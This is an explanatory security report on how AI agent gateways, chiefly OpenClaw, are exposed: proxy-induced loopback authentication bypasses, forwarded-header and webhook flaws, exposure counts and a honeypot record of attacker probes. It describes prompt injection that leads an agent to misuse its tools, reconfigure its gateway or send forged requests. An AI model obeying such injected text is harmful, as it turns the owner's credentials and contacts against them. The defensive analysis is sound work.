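# How AI agent frameworks expose gateways, network surfaces and unauthenticated entry points

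## What an agent gateway is and who can reach it

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions, such as running a command, reading a mailbox or querying a database, and then carries those actions out. The model does none of this itself. It produces text, and some of that text takes the form of a tool call: a structured request that names a tool and gives its parameters. Other software has to read the request and act on it. In many agents that software is a server program, which also accepts messages from users and chat apps and holds the passwords and keys the agent needs. A program of this kind is an agent gateway. (A model gateway has a narrower job. It forwards an organisation's requests to AI model providers and stores the keys for them.)

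A gateway is a server, so its safety depends a good deal on which programs can connect to it. During 2025 and 2026, researchers found that several widely used agent programs accepted commands from unauthenticated users.

### OpenClaw

Much of what researchers know about the problem comes from one program, OpenClaw. It is a free, open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer or a rented server and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot until a trademark dispute in January 2026, then Moltbot for a few days, and took its present name at the end of that month. By the spring it had over 330,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026).

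Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, divide the program into seven components:

- adapters for the chat apps
- the gateway, which passes messages between the other parts
- plug-ins and skills (a skill is mainly a file of instructions for some task)
- the agent runtime, which runs the loop between model and tools
- a memory
- the outside model provider
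- a local execution process, which runs commands on the user's machine

They also sorted the 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway's network interface accounted for 121 of them, more than any other part, and 54 of those were rated high or critical. These counts partly reflect where people looked, and 73 of the advisories came from a single coordinated audit. But the gateway is also a structural concern because whoever controls it can reach every component it connects.

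### One request, from chat message to command

Suppose the owner is on a train and asks her agent over Telegram how much disk space is left on her machine at home.

The gateway receives the message through its Telegram adapter, using a bot token, the password Telegram issues for a bot account. The adapter first checks the sender against a list of approved people. By default, according to OpenClaw's May 2026 security guide, a stranger would get a short pairing code, and the gateway would ignore the message until the owner approved that code. The owner is on the list, so her message goes through. The gateway works out which conversation the message belongs to and queues it, so that two runs can't write to the same history at once.

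OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the next stages. The runtime assembles the model's entire input from standing instructions, skills, the earlier conversation and the new message. It does this every time because the model has no other access to the history. It then sends the input to the model provider, along with the owner's provider key. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, the model responds with either a text reply or a tool call. In this case, it responds with a tool call for a command that reports disk usage.

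The runtime checks the parameters against the format the tool expects and runs the command. By default, for a single trusted owner, OpenClaw allows commands on the host machine without asking for approval. The command runs directly on the host unless the owner has turned on the sandbox, an isolated environment for risky work. The output goes back to the model, which produces either another tool call or the reply. The gateway sends the reply to Telegram and saves the exchange.

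OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises owners to assume that anything in the program's data directory may be secret. The configuration file can contain the gateway's token and provider settings. Other files hold WhatsApp credentials, logins for model providers, and access tokens for outside services the agent uses. The stored transcripts include private messages and tool output, so they may still contain a password the owner pasted into a chat months earlier.

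### Ports, addresses and proxies

A computer can run many server programs at once, and the operating system uses port numbers to tell their traffic apart. A program's bind address determines which machines can reach its port. A program bound to 127.0.0.1, the loopback address (also called localhost), accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. A program bound to 0.0.0.0 listens on every network interface. On a rented server with a public address, this usually lets anyone on the internet connect unless a firewall blocks the port.

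OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* gives port 18789 on loopback as the default. Containers, which isolate a program from the rest of the machine, are an exception. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* explains that loopback inside a container normally reaches only that container, so the gateway there binds to 0.0.0.0 unless the operator configures it otherwise. Inside or outside a container, the gateway will not start on a non-loopback address until the operator has configured some form of login.

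Many operators put a reverse proxy in front of a server program. The proxy receives requests from outside, usually handles the encryption, and passes the requests to the program. The program's connection therefore comes from the proxy, and if the proxy runs on the same machine, the connection's source address is 127.0.0.1, regardless of who sent the original request. To preserve the original address, proxies add it to the request in lines called forwarded headers. Any client can write these headers too, so they are reliable only if the proxy overwrites any the client sent and the program accepts them only from that proxy. A proxy on the program's list of accepted sources is called a trusted proxy.

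Clients mostly connect to OpenClaw's gateway over WebSocket. An ordinary web request ends after one response, but a WebSocket connection stays open and lets both sides send at any time, which suits an agent that reports progress as it works. The standard, *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011), bases its security on the browser's idea of an origin: the scheme, host name and port of a web page, for example "https", "example.com" and 443. Browsers normally stop a page from one origin reading data that belongs to another. With WebSocket, the browser lets the page try to connect and reports the page's origin to the server. The server must then reject origins it does not recognise, because the browser won't do this for it.

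### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person may do. A company mail server does both when it checks an employee's password and then shows them only their own mailbox.

OpenClaw's usual login relies on a shared secret, one token or password that gives every holder the same access. According to OpenClaw's *Tools invoke API*, a caller who presents the secret gets full operator rights, even if the request explicitly asks for fewer. It therefore makes no sense to give the token to a colleague who only needs to read the calendar. The project's security guide assumes one trusted owner per gateway and tells people who don't trust each other to run separate ones. Such people need a trust boundary between them, a line across which requests must be authenticated and checked, and a single OpenClaw gateway does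 not provide one.

A second check, device pairing, covers WebSocket clients. Each phone, laptop or browser identifies itself with its own cryptographic key, and the owner approves new devices. According to OpenClaw, the gateway can approve a new device automatically if it connects directly over loopback, though the device still needs the shared secret where one is in force. OpenClaw also slows down repeated wrong passwords from the gateway's own machine but never locks the caller out, so that the owner's command line keeps working. Both conveniences are reasonable as long as connections from that machine come from the owner.

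These are the defaults as of autumn 2026, and the project has changed its settings over the year. In May the security guide still listed an emergency switch that turned off device checks for the browser control panel, but by October the switch had no effect.

### Four ways to reach a gateway

The simplest way for outsiders to reach a gateway is through a public port, where the gateway listens on an address they can connect to. An owner might choose this in order to use the agent away from home, but it can also happen by accident. Docker, the most common container software, routes published ports through its own forwarding rules, so a port may still be open if the operator has closed it only in the machine's ordinary firewall rules. OpenClaw warns operators to put their restrictions in Docker's forwarding rules.

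A reverse proxy can expose a gateway less obviously. The gateway still listens only on loopback, so a check of its bind address would find nothing wrong, but the proxy forwards requests to it from anyone on the internet. If the gateway ignores the forwarded headers and looks only at the connecting address, every request appears to come from the same machine. The current version of OpenClaw tries to prevent this by refusing to treat a connection as local if it carries forwarded headers from a proxy the operator has not listed.

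Loopback does not shut out the owner's browser, either. Scripts in any page the browser opens run on the owner's machine, so a page on a hostile site can try to connect to 127.0.0.1, and the connection will be local. Wang and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Oasis Security that a malicious page could take over a locally running OpenClaw agent this way during ordinary browsing, with no browser plug-in and no click from the user. The origin check exists to stop this attack. DNS rebinding is one way around weak versions of the check. The attacker changes the address that a site's domain name points to, so that the site's own pages connect to a program on the visitor's machine.

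The last way in is through the agent, which is already connected to the gateway, so the attacker doesn't need a connection. Agents read emails, web pages and files that other people wrote, and a model may treat text in them as instructions, which is called prompt injection. According to OpenClaw, this works even if only the owner can message the agent. The attacker can then use the agent's tools, which in OpenClaw can include one that edits the gateway's own settings. If the agent can fetch web addresses, the attacker can also make it send requests to machines that only its host can reach. This is a form of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request, often with the server's own credentials, to a destination the attacker chose.

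People disagree about whether prompt injection counts as a flaw in the gateway. OpenClaw's maintainers usually close reports of prompt injection unless the reporter shows that it got past a login, a tool policy or a sandbox. They argue that nobody has solved prompt injection in the model itself, so owners should assume that outsiders can manipulate the model and should limit what it can access. That seems right as engineering advice, but it relies heavily on limits that the owner has to set, since by default commands run without approval and outside a sandbox.

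### Why an open gateway differs from an open web page

A stranger who reaches a gateway without a login can use the agent's tools, its stored credentials and the trust the owner's contacts place in it, whereas a web page without a login exposes only its contents.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester who founded the security firm DVULN, said an outsider with access to a misconfigured OpenClaw control panel could read the complete configuration file, including every credential in it, and months of private messages and attachments from every connected chat app (Krebs on Security, 2026). The outsider could also message the owner's contacts under the owner's name. O'Reilly added that, because the owner gets some information through the agent, someone who controls the agent can filter the messages that reach the owner or alter replies before they appear. An ordinary web server has no real equivalent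 of this risk. O'Reilly was describing what the access allows, not what attackers have been seen to do with it.

The outsider may also be able to bypass the model, which might otherwise decline a request that looks malicious. The runtime carries out tool calls, and any program can write one because it is only structured data. OpenClaw's gateway has an always-on web address where an authenticated caller can run a single tool directly, without involving the model. The available tools include those from connected MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to software. The protocol has its own authorisation rules. Calls made through the gateway's address do not trigger the prompts that ask an owner to approve a command.

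OpenClaw blocks its most dangerous tools there by default, including those that run commands, change files, schedule jobs or reconfigure the gateway. This helps against a careless script. It probably helps less against someone who holds the shared secret, because the same secret lets them message the agent with the owner's authority and ask it to run the command. That request goes through the model again, but the model has little reason to refuse a plausible request that appears to come from its owner.

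### Reachable, unauthenticated, exploitable

Reports about exposed gateways often conflate three states. A gateway is reachable if its port accepts connections, unauthenticated if it accepts requests without credentials, and exploitable if a stranger can do harm through it.

Suppose a bookkeeper installs an agent gateway on a rented server. On Monday she binds it to 0.0.0.0 so that she can use it from her phone, and anyone who finds the port gets a login prompt. At this point the gateway is only reachable. On Tuesday she adds a status page without a login. Part of the gateway is now unauthenticated, but the page shows little more than that the program is running. (OpenClaw's gateway also answers basic health checks without credentials.) On Wednesday she can't get a calendar app to connect, so she turns off the login altogether. The gateway is now exploitable, because a stranger can ask the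 agent for her clients' invoices.

An internet scan on any of those three days would have found the same open port. To tell Monday's setup from Wednesday's, whoever runs the scan has to look at how the gateway responds. Even the response can mislead, because a gateway with a login is still exploitable if its token has leaked or a flaw lets callers skip the check. Scans also miss any gateway that listens only on loopback, though a hostile web page in the owner's browser may still reach it.

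## How a reverse proxy made remote visitors look local to OpenClaw

In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly examined gateways for OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, that anyone on the internet could reach. AppSec Adventures' *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls*, which summarizes O'Reilly's article of the same name, attributes many of the exposures to misconfiguration and leftover development defaults. Eight of the gateways he checked by hand had no authentication, according to his comment in *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026). He also reported a flaw that affected fairly careful owners who had kept the gateway on loopback behind a reverse proxy.

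The flaw arose because OpenClaw automatically approved new devices that connected over loopback. A reverse proxy on the gateway's machine also connects over loopback, so OpenClaw treated every visitor who came through the proxy as local.

### One visitor's request

Suppose a visitor at 203.0.113.9 opens the web address of someone else's agent. The owner's server runs both the proxy and the gateway.

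1. The visitor's browser connects to the proxy on the server's public address.
2. The proxy opens a second connection, to the gateway at 127.0.0.1:18789. The source address of this connection is 127.0.0.1.
3. The proxy passes the request along and adds a forwarded header, `X-Forwarded-For`, with the visitor's address, 203.0.113.9.
4. The gateway works out the client's address. It uses the forwarded header only if the connection comes from a proxy listed in the setting `gateway.trustedProxies`. The owner has left that list empty, so the gateway uses the source address, 127.0.0.1.
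5. Since 127.0.0.1 is a loopback address, the gateway treats the visitor as a local client.

Ignoring the header in step 4 was correct because the visitor could have written it. But the gateway then fell back on the source address, wrongly treating the proxy's address as the visitor's.

Accounts differ on how much access this gave remote visitors. *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy* (O'Reilly and Steinberger, 2026) describes the effect as "potentially bypassing authentication and auto-approving device pairing". *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) says that proxied connections bypassed authentication entirely. A complete bypass was probably possible only on gateways without a token or password. The patch adds an outright refusal only for those gateways, which suggests that visitors to a gateway with a password still had to supply it. Until late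 January, though, the gateway didn't require a token or password by default.

Fogel and Cohen traced the code that returns the configuration file back to its first version and found that it had never hidden the secrets in the file. A visitor who had copied the gateway's token or password could still log in after the owner repaired the proxy setup, so owners of exposed gateways also needed to replace that token or password.

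### The fixes of 26 January

The project made three changes on 26 January, which Fogel and Cohen reconstructed from its version history. O'Reilly wrote the first, and Steinberger is listed as its co-author.

After the patch, a client still needs a loopback address to count as local, but the gateway no longer treats a request as local if it carries a forwarded header from a source that is not on the trusted list. The header's presence is enough, whatever address it contains, because it normally means a proxy is involved. Forging a header doesn't help a visitor, since an unverified header can only make the gateway treat a connection as non-local.

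O'Reilly and Steinberger added an automated test that uses almost the same addresses as the example above. It opens a loopback connection to a gateway without a login, includes a forwarded header containing 203.0.113.10, and passes only if the gateway refuses the connection.

This is how the visitor at 203.0.113.9 would have fared before and after the patch:

| Setup | Source address | Forwarded address | Local? | Result |
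| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before: proxy not listed, no login | 127.0.0.1 | ignored | yes | admitted, new device approved automatically |
| After: proxy not listed, no login | 127.0.0.1 | present but unverified | no | refused |
| After: proxy not listed, password set | 127.0.0.1 | present but unverified | no | needs the password, and the owner must approve a new device |
| After: proxy listed, password set | 127.0.0.1 | 203.0.113.9, accepted | no | needs the password, and the owner must approve a new device |

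The patch also added a warning to the program's security audit, a command that checks the owner's settings. The warning appears if the gateway listens on loopback, the control panel is on and the trusted list is empty. These are ordinary settings for a gateway at home, so many owners without a proxy must have received it. The audit could only issue a warning, because the gateway's configuration does not record whether a proxy exists.

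The second change made token mode the fallback for gateways with no login configured. Previously, if the owner had not chosen a login mode, the gateway looked for a password and then a token, and if it found neither, it used a mode called "none", which let everyone in. The third change removed "none" from the available settings, so owners could no longer choose it either.

These two changes mattered even with the header check in place. When the gateway refused a proxied connection because no login was set up, the error message advised the owner to set one up or list the proxy as trusted. As the patch is written, listing the proxy as trusted would have stopped the refusals without adding a login. The visitor would no longer have counted as local, so a new device would still have needed approval, but the gateway would not have required a password.

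The project's changelog places the header check after version 2026.1.24-2. The stable release 2026.1.29 is dated 30 January (OpenClaw, 2026), four days after the three changes, so it and later versions should contain all three.

### How the "none" mode came back

The October 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* again lists "none" as a login mode. The contributor gumadeiras restored it as an explicit option in *Security*, probably in February 2026, judging by the number of the code change.

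The removal had already been partly reversed by then. The code that gumadeiras replaced was again treating a missing login as "none", and the help page told owners who wanted an open loopback gateway to delete their login settings. An owner could therefore still end up in "none" mode by leaving out the login settings, which was the problem in January.

The new version instead requires a token by default. If the owner has not configured a login, the gateway generates a token when it starts and saves it. Local programs must present the token too, which keeps other software on the machine from calling the gateway. The gateway runs without authentication only if the owner sets the mode to "none" in the configuration or at startup, and the setup wizard does not offer that option. In this mode, the gateway logs a warning that all connections are unauthenticated, and it will not start on a local-network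 address.

An explicit "none" overrides any token in the configuration, so an owner who sees a token there can't assume the gateway requires it.

Restricting a gateway to loopback doesn't rule out remote visitors, since the January flaw affected gateways that listened only on loopback. The header check protects an owner who adds a proxy later. According to OpenClaw, a gateway with its login disabled still rejects connections with forwarded headers from a proxy that the owner has not listed.

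### Which address in the header counts

Once an operator lists a proxy as trusted, the gateway relies on the forwarded header, so it matters how the proxy writes that header.

Suppose the visitor at 203.0.113.9 sends a request that already contains an `X-Forwarded-For` line, with the false address 198.51.100.7. A proxy that overwrites the line discards the visitor's version, and the gateway receives:

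`203.0.113.9`

A proxy that appends keeps the visitor's version and adds its own entry on the right:

`198.51.100.7, 203.0.113.9`

A program that reads the first entry now gets the address the visitor made up instead of the correct one, which is in the last entry.

Appending is useful when a request passes through several proxies. Each can add the address it received the request from, so the line records the route. To read such a line safely, a program starts at the right, skips the addresses of known proxies, and stops at the first address that doesn't belong to one, because the visitor may have made up anything further left.

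OpenClaw's network guide states that the gateway takes the client's address from this line but does not specify which entry it uses. GitLab's *CVE-2026-35656* (2026) records a flaw, published on 26 March, in which the gateway could accept forged loopback entries as the client's address if the operator had configured trusted proxies. (A CVE number identifies a publicly disclosed flaw.) Reading the leftmost entry would cause this, though a mistake in skipping known proxies might too. Vulners' *OpenClaw*, from another vulnerability database, lists versions up to 2026.3.22 as affected, so operators need a later version.

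This flaw is in some ways more awkward than O'Reilly's because it affected operators who had followed the advice and filled in the trusted list. According to GitLab, it weakened both login and rate-limit decisions. OpenClaw's example configuration locks an address out for five minutes after ten failed logins in a minute, but it exempts loopback. Under settings like these, a visitor who passes for a local client can keep trying to log in.

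If the proxy overwrites the header, there is only one entry, so the operator doesn't have to know which entry the gateway reads. OpenClaw recommends overwriting and marks the appending setting for nginx, a common proxy program, as bad. In nginx, `$remote_addr` overwrites the header and `$proxy_add_x_forwarded_for` appends to it. With two proxies in a row, an inner proxy that simply overwrote the header would replace the visitor's address with the outer proxy's. OpenClaw's guide therefore also allows a proxy to "safely rebuild" the header, which here would mean keeping the entry the outer proxy added and dropping whatever the visitor wrote.

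Some proxies use a different header, `X-Real-IP`, which holds a single address. The gateway ignores it unless the operator turns on a fallback setting. This default is sensible because a proxy that manages only `X-Forwarded-For` may pass along an `X-Real-IP` header that the visitor wrote.

### The same assumption in webhook handlers

The January header check went into the code for WebSocket connections. OpenClaw also receives webhooks, which are ordinary web requests that an outside service sends to report an event such as a new message. The plug-in for each service checks its own webhooks, and some of those checks contained the same mistake.

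One plug-in connects OpenClaw to BlueBubbles, a program that relays Apple's iMessage. The plug-in's webhook could have a password, but according to OSV's *GHSA-xc7w-v5x6-cc87* (2026), the handler treated any request from a loopback address as authenticated. If the visitor at 203.0.113.9 had sent a made-up message to this webhook through the proxy, the request would have arrived from 127.0.0.1, and the handler, which ignored forwarded headers, would have accepted it without the password.

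The visitor could then inject any messages and reactions into the agent's incoming traffic. The event itself normally names the sender, so a forged event could presumably name someone the owner had already approved. OSV does not describe this step, but it would be the obvious way to get the agent to follow instructions in a fake message.

The project fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-29613, in version 2026.2.12 by requiring the password regardless of address. It affected only owners who had installed the optional plug-in and exposed its webhook through a proxy. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) rates the severity 7.5 out of 10, while OSV gives 5.9 on the same version of the scale. The scores differ because the rating changed on 6 March from an easy attack that discloses data to a harder one that tampers with it, as NVD's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) records. The later rating fits the flaw better, since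 the visitor can insert messages but not read them, and the attack works only in certain setups.

The project needed more than one attempt to remove the assumption. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26316* (2026) describes what seems to be the same flaw under another number and links to one of the same code changes. Vulners' *CVE-2026-26316 OpenClaw has BlueBubbles webhook auth bypass via loopback proxy trust* lists 2026.2.13 as the first fixed version. The version difference may come from a follow-up change, mentioned by OSV, that stopped the handler from accepting passwordless webhooks through a proxy.

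Even after that, the handler had a path for owners who had set no password. It used the connection's address and signs of a proxy to decide whether to accept a request. CVELogic's *OpenClaw* reports that in versions up to 2026.2.19-2, this path could let unauthenticated events through in some setups. The project removed the path and planned to release the fix in 2026.2.21. The handler now has a single authentication path, which is easier to implement correctly than a set of exceptions.

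Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University describe a similar problem with phone calls. The check on webhooks from Twilio, a service that connects programs to the phone network, made an exception for loopback connections. GitLab's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin* records a related weakness, in which someone could bypass the webhook check in certain proxy setups if the plug-in accepted untrusted forwarded headers. BlueBubbles, by contrast, ignored headers that were grounds for distrusting a request.

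The repeats suggest that the January patch fixed one instance of a recurring mistake. In a program designed for one person's computer, it is natural to assume that loopback connections come from the owner, and each developer who writes a separate check can make that assumption again.

### What the gateway does now

After the January patch, a visitor who came through an unlisted proxy could still log in with the right password. By October 2026, an OpenClaw gateway that used a token or password refused requests from an unlisted proxy on the same machine to any route that required the gateway's login, even if the password was correct. Web requests got status 403 ("forbidden") and the error code `proxy_attribution_required`, while WebSocket clients got a message with instructions for the operator to configure `trustedProxies`.

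This will annoy some operators, whose working proxy will break after an update, but it makes the misconfiguration much harder to overlook than a log warning would. The January patch relied on such a warning where the owner had set a password.

Webhook routes with their own checks are exempt. They keep their signature or password checks and ignore forwarded addresses from untrusted sources.

OpenClaw has also narrowed what counts as local. If the operator binds the gateway to an address on a private network, the gateway opens a separate listener on 127.0.0.1, and only connections to that listener count as local. A program on the same machine that connects to the private-network address is treated as remote and needs approval.

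OpenClaw's *trusted proxy auth* tells operators to put only their proxies' addresses on the trusted list, not whole subnets. If an operator lists an entire office network, every machine on it that can connect to the gateway can send a forwarded header that the gateway accepts. Containers make this advice harder to follow, because a proxy's address inside Docker can change and operators may be tempted to list the whole range.

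A short list can still be too broad if it contains 127.0.0.1. An operator with a proxy on the same machine has to list that address, and the January patch gave it as the example. But the entry covers every program on the machine that connects over loopback, since they all have the same source address. OpenClaw excludes such connections from one form of automatic device approval because local callers could forge the headers.

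Some proxies check who the user is and pass the name to the gateway in a header, which makes forgery a more serious problem. GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026) describes a flaw that let another program on the gateway's machine supply such a header. Miggo's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* lists 2026.5.18 as the first stable version with the fix. When the current gateway relies on a proxy to identify users, it rejects loopback proxies unless the operator specifically allows them. Since the test release 2026.3.31-beta.1, OpenClaw has also required the configured token from local programs that connect directly to a gateway in this mode. It previously authenticated them implicitly.

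Tailscale, a private-network service, has a proxy that passes on the user's login name in an identity header, which OpenClaw can accept in place of a token for its control panel. According to NVD's entry for *CVE-2026-32045*, versions before 2026.2.21 also accepted this header on ordinary web routes, where the gateway should have required its token or password.

### What a proxy can and cannot establish

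A reverse proxy can reliably identify only the address from which a visitor connected to it. That address may belong to an office, a phone network or a VPN server with thousands of users, so it doesn't identify a person. The proxy can pass the address to the gateway only for requests that go through the proxy. If the gateway also listens on a public address, a visitor can connect to it directly and bypass the proxy, including any login the operator has set up there.

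A proxy also doesn't authenticate anyone unless the operator configures it to. Many people add one to get encryption, and the padlock in the browser can give the impression that access is restricted. Encryption prevents others on the network from reading the traffic, but without authentication, the proxy forwards a stranger's requests as well as the owner's.

Judging from the published fix, the header check also has a gap. The January code checks for `X-Forwarded-For` or `X-Real-IP`, but some forwarders add neither, because they copy the raw connection from one port to another without reading the web request inside it. If one of these runs on the gateway's machine, the connection arrives from 127.0.0.1 with no forwarded header, and under the patch's logic the gateway would still treat the visitor as local. OpenClaw's current guide doesn't describe this case, but it says forwarded-header evidence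 is what disqualifies a loopback request, which is consistent with this deduction.

The gateway could not easily refuse all such connections, because OpenClaw's default for remote access is an SSH tunnel, an encrypted link that ends on the gateway's machine and opens a local connection from there. The gateway has no obvious way to distinguish this connection from one opened by a plain port forwarder, which, unlike SSH, doesn't check the owner's key or password first.

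The consequences are milder than in January because the gateway now requires a login by default, so a stranger who arrives through a plain forwarder would need the token or password. Wrong guesses would lead to delays but not a lockout, and a stranger with the right secret could add a device without the owner's approval. OpenClaw's guide warns that the delays do not stop someone who can open many loopback connections in parallel, because the gateway checks each password before it delays the response.

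An operator who has to use such a forwarder can turn off both exemptions for local connections. Setting `gateway.nodes.pairing.autoApproveLocal` to false makes every new device wait for approval, and setting `gateway.auth.rateLimit.exemptLoopback` to false applies the lockout to local connections too. With the second setting, a stranger's failed guesses could lock the owner out, because the forwarder's visitors and the owner's command line share the address 127.0.0.1.

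## How many OpenClaw gateways were exposed, and what attackers tried

Published counts of exposed OpenClaw gateways range from a few hundred in January 2026 to more than 600,000 in June. The program spread quickly, but part of the difference comes from how people counted. Nearly all the figures are for reachable gateways, and few researchers established how many of those would have let a stranger in.

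### The counts by date

O'Reilly's search in January found hundreds of exposed servers, according to Krebs on Security. Four companies that scan the internet then published their own counts:

- Censys, in *OpenClaw in the Wild*, tracked a rise from about 1,000 instances to over 21,000 in less than a week.
- Hunt.io published *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) on 3 February.
- João Cruz of the security ratings firm Bitsight reported daily scans in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*.
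- SecurityScorecard, another ratings firm, described its scans in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* and put up a live dashboard.

At the end of March the security blog CyberDesserts searched Censys's data again for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). The largest count of exposed gateways comes from a public "watchboard" that fanweixiao describes in *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*.

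| Date (2026) | Source of the count | Unit | Figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | O'Reilly | control panels | hundreds |
| 31 January | Censys | control panels, by page title | 21,639 |
| 3 February | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* | control panels, by page title | 17,590 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Cruz | distinct instances over the whole period, default port only | over 30,000 |
| about 9 February | SecurityScorecard | instances | 40,214 |
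| about 9 February | SecurityScorecard | unique addresses | 28,663 |
| later in February | SecurityScorecard, via The Register | instances | over 135,000 |
| undated, after the 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's dashboard, via HackMag | instances | over 220,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, from Censys data | live instances on four ports | 63,070 |
| by June | the watchboard | not stated | 605,904 |

SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed OpenClaw instances on 28,663 IP addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

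People often credit the security company Penligent with the figure of 220,000 exposed OpenClaw instances. Bhardwaj's *220,000+ OpenClaw Instances Are Exposed. Here's How to Check Yours* says Penligent found them, but Penligent's *Over 220,000 OpenClaw Instances Exposed to the Internet* reports no scan of its own. Penligent took the number from the site HackMag, which attributed it to SecurityScorecard's dashboard. The 135,000 figure also came from SecurityScorecard, so four of the best-known figures come from one company and can't be used to confirm one another.

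Another doubtful attribution is in HackingPassion's *Three Names in Four Days and 1,800 Servers Leaking Credentials*, which credits O'Reilly with finding over 1,800 panels. That figure is probably not his, because Rekt News credits him with hundreds and another researcher with a range of 900 to 1,900, and the summaries of O'Reilly's own article also give hundreds.

### Why the numbers differ

An internet scanner tries a port on a very large number of addresses. It records each response and compares it with a fingerprint, a set of features typical of one program. For OpenClaw, these might be the title of the control panel's web page, the page's HTTP headers, or its exact contents.

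The number of exposed gateways found depends heavily on the fingerprint used. Hunt.io's researchers applied several to the same database and got 17,590 matches by title, 8,260 by headers and about 6,800 by page contents. Part of the gap arose because they searched for titles on every port but limited the other two searches to two ports that OpenClaw normally uses. Of the panels they found by title, 47% were on the default port, 18789, and 49% were on the standard web ports, 80 and 443, often behind a reverse proxy. If those proportions held elsewhere, Cruz's scan of the default port missed about half of the panels that were online.

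Even so, Cruz's total of over 30,000 is higher than Hunt.io's, probably because it includes every distinct instance that appeared at least once in daily scans over 13 days. If someone deleted a gateway's server during that period and set up another at a new address, the total would normally count two gateways, although only one was online at a time.

SecurityScorecard refreshed its dashboard every 15 minutes but doesn't say in its article whether it removed gateways that went offline from the count, so the 135,000 and 220,000 could be current figures or running totals. Jeremy Turner, the company's vice-president of threat intelligence, attributed the growth to new users. He said that the first count in a typical vulnerability scan is the highest and later counts fall as people install patches, but this one kept rising.

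Counting instances rather than addresses can also inflate a total, because one server may run several gateways, or one gateway may respond both on its own port and through a proxy on port 443. Counting addresses avoids this duplication but counts a gateway again if it moves to a new address.

These differences make trends hard to read. CyberDesserts compared its March count of 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's 135,000 and concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% in six weeks, but the two numbers come from different scanners. The March count is nearly three times Censys's own figure for 31 January. That comparison is also imperfect, because the January search used page titles and the March search used Censys's label for the software on four ports. Exposure may well have peaked in February and then declined, as CyberDesserts argues, but these counts don't establish it.

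The watchboard is even harder to interpret. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* gives an earlier total of 250,586 and says each record includes an activity state, which suggests the list may keep gateways that no longer respond. The watchboard doesn't appear to explain how it finds gateways, and it promotes a commercial service for running agents. Nobody seems to have published a count with a stated method since March, so the number exposed in the second half of 2026 is unknown.

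### How many were open without a login

Censys gave no percentage but reported that most of the instances it saw still required a token. Cruz's account of how owners set up their gateways helps explain why.

During setup, an owner who wants to use the agent from anywhere chooses the "LAN" option, which makes the gateway listen on every network interface. The browser then can't identify the owner's device because the connection isn't encrypted. In the versions Cruz examined, the error message named a setting that turned off the device check. An owner who used that setting was still asked for a token or password.

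A gateway set up this way was reachable and protected only by a token or password. That secret could be very weak, since Cruz found that the gateway accepted the single letter "a". Detecting a login prompt with a scanner doesn't reveal whether the secret is strong.

According to HackingPassion, which gives the only breakdown of O'Reilly's findings, eight panels were completely open, 47 had working authentication, and the rest were "somewhere in between". O'Reilly's own comment, cited earlier, supports the eight but refers to gateways he had checked by hand, so the eight can't be treated as a share of all 1,800. If the eight and the 47 belong to the same group, he checked at least 55 gateways, and at most about 15% of those were fully open. Nothing suggests that he chose them at random. HackingPassion is also not an especially reliable source for the 47, since it gives the wrong port for the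 control panel.

Other accounts do not distinguish exposed instances from unauthenticated ones. A University of Hong Kong security alert, *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, describes more than 900 exposed instances as unauthenticated.

Better figures would be difficult to collect because a researcher may have to use someone else's machine without permission to find out what a stranger can do on a gateway. Cruz says his team tested only its own instances and did not interact with any exposed ones outside its control.

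Counts of "vulnerable" gateways also need careful reading because reports differ. Infosecurity Magazine reported that 63% of the deployments SecurityScorecard observed were vulnerable, while SecurityScorecard's own article gives 35.4%. The lower share matches the later figures in Penligent's article (15,200 vulnerable addresses out of 42,900), so the total had changed between the two reports, and the method may have changed too.

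Hunt.io described all of the roughly 17,500 instances it counted as vulnerable to one flaw, CVE-2026-25253, which the project fixed in version 2026.1.29. But 8.8% of the panels already had OpenClaw in their titles and probably ran that version or a later one. Hunt.io also described the flaw as a web address that gives stored keys to anyone who requests it. According to Penligent's summary of the NVD entry, the control panel instead sends its token to a server named in a crafted link. If the NVD entry is right, an attacker has to get someone to open the link, so a count of open ports is a poor measure of how many owners are at risk.

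### What a decoy gateway recorded

In January, Fogel and Cohen of Pillar Security set up a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an OpenClaw gateway on port 18789, to record what attackers send. The first probes arrived within minutes. The traffic came from seven addresses, of which one sent 67% and the next busiest 13%.

Some visitors tried prompt injection, but others bypassed the model by connecting to the gateway's WebSocket interface and calling its functions directly. Broadly, they tried to confirm that the gateway was genuine, find out what it was connected to, and then access its settings, conversations and commands. Requests for the list of connected devices made up 16% of the traffic. An attacker could use this list to look for other machines to break into. One visitor posed as the official control panel and sent ordinary browser details.

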